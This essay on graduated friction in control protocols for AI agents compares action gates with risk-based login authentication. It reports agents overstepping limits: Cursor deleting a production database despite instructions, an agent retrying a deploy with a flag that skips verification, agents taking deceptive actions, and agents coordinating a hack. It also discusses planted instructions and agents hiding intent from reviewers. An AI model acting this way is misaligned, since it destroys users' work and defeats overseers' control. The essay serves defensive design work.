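# Graduated friction instead of binary blocking in control protocols for AI agents

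## What a gate on an AI agent's actions has to decide

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. These actions change things outside the conversation, so developers often add a gate, which is software that checks each proposed action before it runs and chooses a response. The simplest gate can only allow or block an action. A gate with graduated friction can also make an action slower or harder without refusing it, for example by adding a delay, a request for proof or a second check, and it adds more friction when an action looks more dangerous. Many websites treat logins this way, asking for extra proof of identity only when a sign-in looks unusual. The gate is one part of a control protocol, the set of rules by which the gate, other models and people limit the harm an agent could do, without assuming that the agent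 is trustworthy.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project. The agent finds sixty files that look unused and proposes a command to delete them. Deleting them is harmless if they are build output that the next compile will regenerate, but not if one of them is the only copy of a colleague's unfinished work. The command is the same in both cases, so the gate has to check circumstances such as what the programmer asked for, whose files they are, and whether a backup exists.

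Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the gate on the company's coding agent, describes a similar case. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's files. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete, though the user may have meant only the local copies. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) gives the opposite case, in which deleting database records looks alarming until the context shows that the user asked to clean up test data.

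An AI agent can finish a wrong deletion before anyone notices. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor deleted the production database and backups of a small software company, PocketOS, with a single call to its cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reported that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. A gate, unlike such instructions, does not depend on the agent's compliance. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that writing a security policy into the agent's prompt helped only modestly, while enforcing it in separate software gave direct control over what the tools did.

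### The ladder of responses

Between running the sixty-file deletion and refusing it for good, a gate has six other options. From the least interference to the most, the ladder is:

1. Allow: the deletion runs at once, and if it was a mistake the owner of the files bears the whole loss.
2. Allow and log: the deletion runs and the gate keeps a record, which costs a little storage now and an investigator's time later.
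3. Notify: the deletion runs and the programmer gets a message about it, paying with a moment's attention and perhaps with a restore from backup.
4. Ask for proof or delay: the gate holds the command until the agent has justified it, narrowed it or waited, and the programmer pays in a slower task.
5. Resample: the gate has the agent produce its next action again, once or several times, and compares or chooses among the results, so the operator pays for extra computation.
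6. Defer to a more trusted model: another model takes over the step, and the operator pays for it in money, in time or, if the trusted model is less capable, in worse work.
7. Human review: a person reads the command and approves or refuses it, which costs the reviewer minutes and leaves the agent idle.
8. Hard block: the gate refuses, no score, explanation or approval within the session can lift the refusal, and if the deletion was harmless the programmer has to do without it or do it by hand.

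Many refusals in working systems are less strict than the eighth step. Anthropic's documented settings for Claude Code include some rules that block an action whatever the user says and others that give way if the user has asked for exactly that action. For example, the agent may overwrite a project's shared history if the user asks it to force-push a particular branch, which is the command that overwrites it, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo".

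Published designs use different steps of the ladder. *AgentTrust* (2026) has four verdicts (allow, warn, review and block), and an action that draws a warning still runs, so the warning is only a notification. Even the mildest friction in *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) requires the agent to narrow an operation or state its intended scope before going ahead. For riskier actions, which include broad changes to files and so presumably the sixty deletions, the agent must justify the action in terms of the user's task. It must also get the user's confirmation if sensitive data, lasting changes or outside accounts are involved.

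*RATION* (2026) blocks any call that breaks an explicit rule. When a call would exceed a softer limit on behaviour, the gate holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then checks whatever the agent proposes next. After each interruption, the gate multiplies the limit by 1.5, so a soft limit of 20 deletions would become 30 and then 45. This keeps the gate from repeatedly stopping a busy agent at the same level of activity. But an agent that persists also meets less friction each time, which seems a poor property if one is worried about the agent itself.

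*AIRGuard* has the longest ladder of these designs, with seven responses: allow, audit, ask, inspect, sandbox, quarantine and block. Qin and colleagues want to avoid treating every uncertain action as either harmless or fatal. Reading a script before running it, or running it in an isolated copy of the workspace, can give the gate more information before it decides. A risk estimate can only move an action to a stricter response; a low estimate never authorises something the task did not call for. On one benchmark, the gate cut the share of successful attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% with no defence to 5.5%, but this comparison gives little evidence of how much the middle steps contributed. Errico adds the case where the gate cannot yet tell whether an action is legitimate. If an agent starts changing credentials outside the usual maintenance window, the gate suspends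 the action until further validation or a person settles the question.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A gate needs some measure of danger to choose a step. It can give each action a risk score, a number that is higher when harm seems more likely. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100 and lets an action run if its score is below a threshold, the score at which the gate moves from one response to the next. A two-way gate has one threshold, and a gate that chose among all eight steps by score alone would have seven.

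Two rates describe how well a check works at a given threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms; a check that flagged everything would miss nothing and have a false alarm rate of 100%. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, and it does not depend on the check.

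All three assume that someone can say which actions are harmful, but people may well disagree. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one concerned with compliance, and label 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Agreement among the three reviewers was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for people, and ordinary traffic contains far more clear cases, but any miss rate still depends on who labels the actions.

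### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 10 of these are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. A check that misses 10% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 9 of the 10, but it would also flag about 1,000 harmless actions. Reviewing these roughly 1,009 flags at three minutes each would take about 50 hours, a full day's work for six or seven people.

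In general, with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are real is

*b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, harmless traffic dominates the sum. Eliminating misses would raise the share of flags that are real only from 9 in 1,009 to 10 in 1,010, whereas cutting the false alarm rate by 90% would raise it to 9 in 109.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computers for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate as low as about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson also believed, without having measured it, that a security officer who got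 mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all of them, even when there was time to check each one.

Test results easily hide this problem because test sets contain so many harmful cases. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), 1,881 of the 2,828 transcripts on planted instructions are harmful. On that mix, more than 99% of the flags from the check in the worked example would be correct. On the company's traffic, with the same error rates, under 1% are. The paper therefore avoids measures that shift with the base rate and reports how much harm a monitor catches while flagging under 10% of harmless conversations. Even that limit is loose for real use, since it would allow nearly 1,000 false alarms in 10,000 harmless conversations.

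The 10 harmful actions are an assumption. For a sense of scale, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the Claude model to classify about a million tool calls by customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Most irreversible actions are harmless, such as an ordinary email to a customer. But at a rate of 0.8%, the company in the example would have 800 of them a day, and reviewing just those would take a person 40 hours.

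A two-way gate has to settle the 1,009 flags without anyone reading them. If it blocks them all, it stops about 1,000 harmless actions, some 110 for each harmful one. If the operator raises the threshold to spare the harmless ones, more harm gets through. Anthropic measured a similar exchange on its own gate, where a quick first check flags actions and a slower second check reconsiders only those. The first check alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second check added, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. In the worked example that would mean about 8,100 fewer false alarms a day and one more harmful action let through. It looks like a good trade, unless the one is a production database. (The miss rates rest on only 52 real cases, so they could be well off.)

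Intrusion detection poses the same dilemma. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly and that ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. For AI agents, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) shows how intermediate steps can reduce the number of actions people have to review. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions by the coding agent Codex inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, an area with restricted permissions, and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval, but a reviewing model handled them instead, approving 713 and denying 7. After a denial, the agent found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. These figures show how much human attention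 the arrangement saved, but not how many of the 713 approvals were wrong.

The review budget is the number of actions people can review properly in a given time. With a budget of 100 a day, the company in the example must handle about 900 flags some other way. It can hire more reviewers or send each of them more requests, up to a point, but Turan argues that a guard which sends a person 500 requests a day may be less safe than one which sends 5, because the person stops reading. A graduated gate therefore needs a rule for which response to give at each score, within a fixed review budget. That rule depends on how much harm, delay or work a miss, a false alarm and each response would cause.

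### Three sources of harm

The gate has to consider why the sixty files could be in danger as well as the score. The agent may have made an honest mistake, an outsider may have planted instructions in something the agent read, or the agent may be pursuing an aim of its own. Anthropic divides honest mistakes into misunderstanding and overeagerness, and holds that the defence in every case is to block the action. That is reasonable for a gate that can only allow or block. A ladder complicates it, because several of the middle steps rely on somebody's word, and whose word can be trusted depends on the source of the harm.

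Questions work fairly well when the agent is making an honest mistake. An agent that has to list what it is about to delete may notice that a folder is shared, and the programmer can say in a few seconds whether the request covered deleting it. In these cases, the gate mostly lacks information about what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its check had detected the danger but was wrong about whether something the user had said amounted to consent.

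Planted instructions can make the agent's explanation of its action unreliable. Qin and colleagues give the example of a document that labels an outside web address as an "audit" endpoint. An agent that has accepted the label will sincerely justify sending data there, and asking it again with the same document in view may well produce the same answer. The gate does better to judge the action against what the user asked for. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the median span from the agent's first harmful commitment to the harmful act was two messages in these attacks, so someone who reads the log in the evening will be too late to stop it. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewing model denied 90.2% of synthetic cases of planted instructions and 90.3% of overeager actions, so these figures don't suggest that mistakes are harder to catch. The model denied 99.3% of the planted-instruction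 cases that involved running outside code, leaking secrets or uploading data. The overall rate is lower because it includes destructive deletions and data tampering, where the model let cases through mostly because it judged them not serious enough to stop.

The third source is an agent that, in Anthropic's description, pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions, for example to protect another model or to shape an evaluation. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to, but it knew of none outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The following month, agents at OpenAI coordinated a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, which METR examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,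 reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An explanation from an agent of this third kind is very weak evidence of its intent, and asking for one may teach the agent which explanations the gate accepts. Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewing model does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. For attempts to break out of a test environment, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, without asking the agent to explain itself.

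A gate can rarely identify which of the three causes is behind an action, because it has only the command and some context to go on. Planted instructions are more likely if the agent has just read an unfamiliar web page, and a misunderstanding is more likely if the request was vague. When there are no such cues and the loss would be permanent, an independent check, review by a person who can see the actual command, or a block is safer because none of them depends on the agent's own account.

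## How risk-based authentication turns a score into low, medium and high risk

Websites that use risk-based authentication ask for extra proof of identity only when a login looks unusual. Someone who enters the correct password may have stolen it, so the service compares each login with the user's earlier ones and computes a risk score. If it demanded a second proof, such as a code sent to the user's phone, at every login, many honest users would give up.

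Almost no data is available on the algorithms and features that online services use for risk-based authentication, according to *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023). The best-known public method is a scoring formula from LinkedIn, which Freeman, Jain and colleagues tested on real logins in *Who Are You?* (2016). Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, who later tried the formula on a much larger service, write in *Pump Up Password Security!* (2022) that Google and Amazon probably use something like it.

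### The score

A login reveals a network address, from which the service can work out the internet provider and the country. The browser also sends a description of itself, which gives its version, the operating system and the type of device. Freeman and colleagues compare how probable these features would be if an attacker were logging in with how probable they would be if it were the real user. Their score is

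*S* = ∏ [ *p*(attack | *x*) × *p*(*x*) / *p*(*x* | user) ] × *p*(user | attack) / *p*(user | legitimate)

The symbol ∏ means that the service works out the bracket for each feature *x*, such as the provider or the browser, and multiplies the results. The terms are:

- *p*(attack | *x*): the chance that a login with this feature is an attack, which the service estimates from lists of addresses and browsers with a bad reputation.
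- *p*(*x*): the share of all logins on the site that have this feature.
- *p*(*x* | user): the share of this user's own legitimate logins that have it.
- *p*(user | attack): the chance that an attack is aimed at this user. Without better information, the service treats all users as equally likely targets.
- *p*(user | legitimate): this user's share of all legitimate logins.

By Bayes' rule, the product of the first two terms is proportional to how common the feature is among attackers. So the bracket is large when attackers often have the feature and the user rarely does.

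Suppose a site has 10,000 users, and one of them, Anna, logs in about as often as the average user. Her home internet provider accounts for 20% of the site's logins and 80% of hers, and her usual browser accounts for 30% of the site's and 90% of hers. One day a login with her password comes from a foreign hosting company and an unusual browser. All the probabilities here are invented.

| | Ordinary login | Odd login |
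|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0.001 × 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.00025 | 0.05 × 0.005 / 0.001 = 0.25 |
| Browser | 0.001 × 0.30 / 0.90 ≈ 0.00033 | 0.001 × 0.02 / 0.005 = 0.004 |
| User | 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 1 | 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 1 |
| Score | about 0.00000008 | 0.001 |

The odd login scores about 12,000 times higher. A factor of 50 comes from the hosting company's bad reputation, and the remaining factor of 240 comes from Anna hardly ever using that provider or browser.

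If Anna has never used the hosting company, her share is zero and the formula breaks down. The service therefore reserves a little probability for things it has not seen yet, which is called smoothing. A new address from Anna's usual provider gets more of this probability than a new address in a country she has never logged in from. One early version treated a login from a new country as only half as probable as one from the most common provider in the most common country. Freeman and colleagues thought this was far too lenient. When they changed the assumption, the share of attacks they caught at a false alarm rate of 10% rose from 43% to 88%.

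The formula also makes two assumptions that are not quite true. It treats the features as independent, although phone browsers turn up more often on phone networks. It also assumes that attackers do not adapt their features to the victim, which is reasonable for an attacker working through a list of a million stolen passwords but wrong for one who has studied Anna.

At a 10% false alarm rate, the best version caught 95% of a real attack by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and 77% of the accounts that LinkedIn's security team had identified as compromised. A simpler rule, flagging any login from a new country, caught 99% of the botnet attack but under 7% of the compromised accounts. The comparison on compromised accounts is a bit unfair to the simpler rule, because LinkedIn's defences already included it and those accounts had slipped past them.

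### From a score to a threshold

The scale of the score is arbitrary, so a score of 0.001 is neither high nor low until someone sets a threshold. Freeman and colleagues propose two thresholds. The service lets the user in if the score is below the lower one (low risk), asks for more information if it is between the two (medium risk), and refuses if it is above the upper one (high risk). They call the acceptable false alarm rate a business decision and describe their own choice of 10% as arbitrary but reasonable.

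Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021), in *What's in Score for Website Users*, chose their thresholds in a more informative way. The operator first picks a kind of attacker and the share of such attackers to stop. To stop 99% of 1,000 simulated attacks, for example, the operator sorts them by score and sets the threshold between the tenth and eleventh lowest scores, so that ten attacks get through. The operator then replays the site's real logins in order. For each login, the software restores the records as they stood at that moment, computes the score, applies the threshold and notes whether the user would have faced a challenge. The results show how often stopping a given share of those attackers would have interrupted honest users.

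This only works if the score has enough possible values. The same study tested a simpler score, which counts how many features match something in the user's history. With few features, the score can take only a few values, and moving the threshold one step cut the share of targeted attacks stopped from 98% to 75%. A gate that has a model rate each agent action as low, medium or high has the same problem, since there are only two places to put a threshold.

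### What the Telenor logins showed

Wiefling and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2022 with a year of data from the login service of Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company. The data covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts, of which 12.5 million succeeded. They considered four attackers, all of whom have the victim's password:

- The naive attacker logs in from a random address anywhere in the world.
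- The VPN attacker knows the victim's country and uses an address there, along with a popular browser.
- The targeted attacker also knows the victim's location, device and browser, and imitates them.
- The very targeted attacker is not simulated. Telenor's security team had identified 87 successful account takeovers, and the researchers replayed those.

The table gives the number of logins per challenge for the median user with a history of 12 logins. "Stopped" means the attacker's score was high enough to trigger a challenge, which some attackers would pass.

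| Share of attackers stopped | Naive | VPN | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | no challenges | 12 | 12 |

Raising the share of targeted attackers caught from 90% to 98% doubles the number of challenges, and raising it from 98% to 99.9% quadruples it. But about 97% of the attacks the researchers identified came from a different country than the victim, so a threshold aimed at naive attackers would already catch most of them.

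The real takeovers were much harder to catch. A threshold that caught 68 of the 87 (78%) meant challenging the median user at 2 of 12 logins. Catching four more meant challenging that user at 7 of 12. Catching 78 or 82 (90% or 94%) meant a challenge at every login, so the score no longer helped decide when to challenge.

For Telenor customers with 12 logins on record, stopping 99% of targeted attackers meant a challenge at one login in four. That seems too often to support the conclusion by Wiefling and colleagues that the method rarely asks for more proof, even when it stops more than 99% of targeted attackers. Most customers also had fewer than 12 logins on record, since they logged in 3.8 times on average. With only four, the same target meant a challenge every second time. The researchers looked at 12 logins to allow a comparison with their 2021 study, which followed 780 users of a website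 for medical students. On that site, stopping 99% of targeted attackers took one challenge in 12 logins. The same formula and target can evidently require three times as many challenges on another service, so an operator has to measure the challenge rate on its own traffic.

### Rare users and unfamiliar tasks

People who seldom log in face more challenges. With a threshold that stopped 99% of VPN and targeted attackers, a typical daily user at Telenor had to give more proof at every fourth login, while those who logged in weekly or less often had to do so almost every time. Wiefling and colleagues attribute this to people updating their browsers or getting new addresses between visits. The formula also raises their scores. If Anna logged in a tenth as often, her share of legitimate logins would be a tenth as large, and all her scores, including those for ordinary logins, would be ten times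 higher.

Each person who rarely logs in faces a small burden, perhaps one challenge a month. But someone who has not seen a challenge for months may no longer be able to answer it. To treat people who log in less than monthly about as gently as daily users, Telenor would have had to accept stopping 97% of targeted attackers instead of 99.5%.

An agent with an unfamiliar task is like a rare user. Suppose a coding agent has spent months editing web pages, and its user now wants it to move a database. Nearly every command it needs will be missing from its record, so a gate that scores unfamiliarity will flag one harmless step after another. Some extra friction is probably justified, because the agent may be more likely to make mistakes. But the interruptions all fall on one task, and they do little to separate its dangerous steps from its routine ones.

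One remedy is to vary the threshold with the length of a user's login history. Scores at Telenor fell as users built up a history, so Wiefling and colleagues tried a threshold that started high and fell with the scores. After training on the first 100,000 legitimate logins, it stopped more than 99% of each kind of simulated attacker, and the median user never faced a challenge at more than half of their logins. But the result depended heavily on which logins they used for training. Across different stretches of the year, the simplest version stopped from 86% to 99% of targeted attackers.

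Microsoft's Entra service, which manages logins for other organisations, is even more lenient. It switches off the check for unfamiliar sign-ins while new users are in a "learning mode" that lasts at least five days, and users can return to this mode after a long period of inactivity. Five days without any check would be reckless for an agent that can delete a production database in nine seconds. A gate could still suspend the familiarity check for a new kind of task if it kept the checks that do not depend on history, such as whether the action is reversible and whether the user asked for it.

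### How administrators choose the levels

Many organisations don't set thresholds themselves but buy a service that labels each login as low, medium or high risk. An administrator only chooses the response to each label. Microsoft's label reflects how confident the company is that someone has compromised the account, not how much damage an intruder could do. High means Microsoft is highly confident, and low means there are anomalies but less certainty. Microsoft's *Configure and enable risk policies* recommends asking for a second proof of identity at medium or high sign-in risk rather than blocking, which sometimes keeps legitimate users from their work.

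Markert, Schnitzler and colleagues (2022), in *As soon as it's a risk, I want to require MFA*, studied what administrators do with such labels by giving 28 of them a copy of Amazon's settings page and then interviewing them. The default settings allowed low-risk logins. For medium and high risk, they used "optional MFA" (multi-factor authentication), which asks for a second proof on top of the password only from users who have already set one up and lets everyone else in.

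All but one of the 28 administrators made the settings stricter. At medium risk, 23 required a second proof. At high risk, 17 required it and 10 blocked the login. A blocked customer travelling abroad could only call the helpdesk or shop elsewhere. Even at low risk, 19 chose something stricter than allowing the login. The company in the exercise was fictitious, so nobody had to deal with angry customers, and administrators at a real company might be more careful.

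Some of this strictness came from misunderstandings. Nine administrators thought "optional MFA" meant that the person logging in could skip the second proof, which would make it useless against a thief. Four misread the risk levels, for example as categories of users. Eight said that uncertainty about how the system computed the levels had affected their choices. Some reasoned that they had to treat all the levels alike because they could not tell them apart, and four required a second proof at every level, which removed the gradation they were supposed to configure. The page also left out a fourth outcome, no risk, so administrators could easily miss that even a "low" risk login had something unusual about it.

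The administrators had to choose between asking for further verification and blocking without knowing how many honest users would fall into each risk level, and one of them complained that there was no way to try out the settings. Amazon's documentation recommended running the system for two weeks in an audit mode, which only observes, before enforcing anything. Microsoft has administrators start a new policy in a report-only mode. Anyone who sets the tiers for an agent's gate could do the same, and it would take very little effort.

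### What carries over to agents

Setting a separate threshold for each kind of attacker also suits control protocols for AI agents. An operator could collect one set of test cases for honest mistakes, one for planted instructions and one for an agent pursuing its own aims, then measure how much friction it would take to stop 90% or 99% of each. A single average would hide differences like those at Telenor, where one set of thresholds stopped 99.4% of simulated targeted attackers but only 83% of the real takeovers.

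Freeman and colleagues also classify features by how easily an attacker can copy them. Faking a browser's user-agent string takes almost no effort, while getting an IP address from the right provider takes some. By the same reasoning, a gate should give more weight to facts the agent does not write itself than to the agent's stated reasons.

Replaying real traffic also works for agents, but the acceptable stop rate is much lower. One challenge in 12 logins is tolerable because each user answers their own. At the company with 100,000 agent actions a day, stopping one action in 12 would produce about 8,300 stops, while a review budget of 100 allows only one in 1,000. A replay is also less reliable for agents, because a stopped agent may find another route or give up, and the recorded session shows neither. The count of sessions with at least one stop should be about right, but the count of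 later stops within a session is closer to a guess.

Comparing a user with their own past is much harder to transfer to agents. Anna is the same person from one month to the next, and her habits change slowly. One agent program may run thousands of sessions a day for different people with different jobs, and a new model or a rewritten prompt can change its behaviour overnight. At Telenor, when the service kept less than six months of records, it challenged even daily users at almost every login under the stricter thresholds for targeted attackers. An agent whose model changes every few months might never build a comparable record. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that current frameworks for deploying agents do not keep records of normal behaviour across sessions.

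Microsoft is trying to supply the missing identity by giving each agent an account. Its system learns what each agent normally does and flags an agent that tries to reach unfamiliar resources or signs in unusually often. Administrators can then block agents with a high risk level. Microsoft notes that all of these detections currently run offline, and its offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports. Blocking may therefore help contain an agent that misbehaves for a week, but it comes too late to prevent a single deletion.

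Identity records can help detect a stolen password because a different person is then using the account. Even a perfect record would be less useful against a planted instruction, which leaves the same agent in place with the same credentials and often the same kinds of action. For example, an email to the wrong recipient looks much like all the agent's other emails. It would probably be more useful to compare an action with what agents did in other sessions where users made similar requests. The task would then replace the user in the formula.

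Finally, confirmed attacks are scarce. Telenor's security team noticed 87 takeovers among 12.5 million successful logins, or about 7 in a million, and may have missed others. The score caught 78% of the 87, but with so few cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 86%.

Feeding every suspected attack back into the score adds data but can make the score worse. When Wiefling and colleagues raised the score of any address or browser that had appeared in failed logins, honest users faced more challenges for the same level of protection. Attackers tend to use popular browsers, so other people using those browsers came under suspicion. LinkedIn's more carefully built reputation scores did help, and without them the share of compromised accounts caught fell from 77% to 60%. A list of commands that agents have misused would have the same problem as the failed logins,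 because deleting files and sending messages are also everyday work. Until there are more confirmed cases, operators will have to calibrate mostly on simulated harm, and the Telenor results suggest that they should expect to miss real harm more often than simulated harm.

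## What a login challenge costs honest users and attackers

A risk score determines which logins get a challenge, and the challenge helps to the extent that honest users pass it and attackers fail it. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) studied both groups across 14 kinds of challenge at Google.

Their data include more than 350,000 hijacking attempts. Bots made 300,000, phishers (who trick people into typing their passwords into fake pages) made about 51,000, and attackers targeting a particular victim made 453. To find the phishers, the researchers took 400,000 accounts whose passwords phishers had recently stolen and looked for later sign-ins that reused the same tools. They did not use Google's own risk analysis because it might have biased the sample towards attackers that Google already recognised. The bot sample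 is less neutral because Google's bot detector identified the bots.

The researchers collected 1.2 million challenges for honest users, 300,000 in each of four situations. The most relevant situation is a sign-in from an unfamiliar device and network, since a risk-based system would normally challenge it. A few of these users may have been hijackers, so honest users probably do slightly better than the figures suggest.

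| Challenge | Honest users who pass | Phishers who pass | Odds of an attack after a pass | Odds after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device prompt (tapping "Yes" on a linked phone) | 38% | 1% | × 0.03 | × 1.6 |
| Code in a text message | 62% | 4% | × 0.06 | × 2.5 |
| Last login location | 77% | 90% | × 1.2 | × 0.4 |

### How a pass changes the odds

The odds of an attack are the number of attackers for each honest user. A pass changes them as follows:

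odds after a pass = odds before × (share of attackers who pass / share of honest users who pass)

If phishers make 100 of every 1,000 unfamiliar sign-ins and Google asks everyone for a text-message code, 558 of the 900 honest users and 4 of the 100 phishers pass. The ratio of phishers to honest users falls from 1 to 9 before the challenge to about 1 to 140 among those who pass, roughly a fifteenth of what it was.

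If Google asks for the last login location instead, 693 honest users and 90 phishers pass. That is about one phisher for every eight honest users, slightly worse than before, so passing is not evidence that a user is honest. Phishers probably know the answer because they ask victims for it on the fake page. Among those who gave an answer, phishers were wrong 8% of the time and honest users 11%.

A failed challenge is weaker evidence, because the text-message code would stop 342 honest users along with the 96 phishers. A service that treated every failure as an attack would be wrong almost four times out of five. Most honest users who fail skip the challenge or give up rather than enter a wrong code, in many cases presumably because they don't have the phone with them.

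The share of attackers stopped can be misleading on its own. A code sent to a backup email address stopped 92% of phishers, but only 5% of honest users on unfamiliar devices passed it. Since 8% of phishers passed, passing was, if anything, weak evidence that someone was a phisher.

A challenge can also work against one kind of attacker and not another. The location question stopped every bot that faced it, though the sample was tiny. The text-message code let through 24% of targeted attackers, so a pass reduces the odds that a sign-in is a targeted attack only to about two-fifths of what they were. The device prompt let through 10%. Doerfler and colleagues suggest that it did better than text messages partly because it shows the account's owner what kind of device is signing in and from where, while a text message contains only a code. A programmer who has to confirm an agent's action would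 presumably also do better with a list of the affected files than with a request for approval alone.

### Which challenge to offer

Google selects the strongest challenge that the account's real owner can probably meet. If the account has a linked phone or other device, Google offers only device-based challenges. Otherwise, it falls back to a code sent to a backup email address, then to questions the owner should be able to answer, and finally to proof of access to any phone, which mainly slows down bots.

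The second rule is never to offer a weaker kind of challenge to a user who has failed one. Suppose Google had offered the location question to everyone who failed the text-message code. If success at the two were independent, about 91% of honest users and about 90% of phishers would have got in, so the text-message code would have been almost useless as a test.

The same rule makes sense for an agent. In an example from Anthropic, an agent's deploy command fails a pre-check, the agent retries with a flag that skips verification, and the company's gate blocks the retry. By the same logic, an agent whose command fails a dry run should not be allowed to proceed by arguing that the failure doesn't matter.

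The second rule is hard on honest users without their phones, who may have to wait until they are back on a device or network that Google recognises. About 52% of challenged sign-ins did not succeed in the same session, compared with 10.5% of sign-ins with only a password. But 97% of users who failed a challenge got into their accounts within a week, during which they could find the phone or go back to their usual computer. Among users who failed a password-only sign-in, 95.8% got in within a week.

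The weekly figure understates how much the challenge inconvenienced users. Someone who needed a boarding pass on a hotel computer but only read the email at home three days later counts as a success. But some of the 52% were hijackers, whom the challenge was meant to stop.

People pass login challenges much more often when they are prepared for them. Those who had signed up to give a second proof at login passed the device prompt 76% of the time and the text-message code 82%. They expected the challenge and were more likely to have a phone ready. An operator could get some of the same benefit by telling the agent in advance what evidence the gate will require, as long as the agent cannot make it up.

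### What friction costs people who pass

*Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods* (Wiefling, Patil and colleagues, 2020) analysed how 451 of 592 people recruited online confirmed a login by email. Some received a code in the body of the email, some in both the body and the subject line, and others received a link. Confirming took a median of 34 seconds. Entering the code or following the link took three to six of those seconds, so most of the delay came from waiting for the email and opening it.

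At least 95% of each group passed on the first attempt, compared with the 5% who passed Google's backup email challenge. These participants were paid to finish, so their success shows that the step is easy but doesn't show whether most people would bother with it.

The link protects better than a code against a phisher who relays everything the victim types to the real site, because there is no code to relay. But 15% of people who got a link said they felt anxious, about twice the share among those who got a code. The researchers think this is because people have learned not to click on links in emails.

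How often people face a challenge also matters. *More Than Just Good Passwords?* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2020) reports a study in which 65 participants completed seven tasks on a file-storage site, using three devices in two rooms. One group had to enter an emailed code at every login, one only on a new device, one only in a new location, and one never. Participants who were challenged occasionally found the challenges significantly less annoying than participants who were challenged at every login, and felt about as secure. With around 16 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in how secure they felt. A login took a median of 42 seconds with a challenge and roughly 10 without.

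The participants attributed their feelings of security to the extra step itself, so a question that every phisher could answer might have reassured them just as much.

### Notifications and silence

The mildest friction is a notification sent after a login. Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, tested this on 229 people who thought they were in a study of mental rotation. Of these, 110 received a notification just after logging in, and the other 119 received one unexpectedly, about a login from California that they had not made. Within two days, 26 of the 119 (22%) had changed their passwords, as they should have, while none of the 110 had.

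Everyone with a legitimate login stayed silent, but so did 78% of those with a malicious one. A reaction is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, while silence cuts the odds of an attack by only about a fifth. If a gate notifies a programmer of a deletion and gets no reply, it should not record this as approval.

Of the 119 people, 25 could not remember the notification. Others dismissed it without much thought, suspected it was a scam or did not understand it. Seven said the account was not worth protecting, so a notification from a bank would probably work better. But the researchers had based this one on the most common features of 72 real notifications, and it contained the information people needed.

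People understood the message better if they had just logged in themselves. Someone who wakes up to a message about what an agent did overnight lacks that context. Notifying the user seems reasonable when the action is easy to undo, but inadequate as the only safeguard against a permanent loss.

### Asking an agent for a reason

Because an agent has no linked phone to tap, the gate could instead challenge it by asking for a reason, trying the action in a dry run, granting a narrower permission or imposing a delay. Each of these challenges can be tested the same way, with harmless actions in place of honest users and harmful ones in place of attackers.

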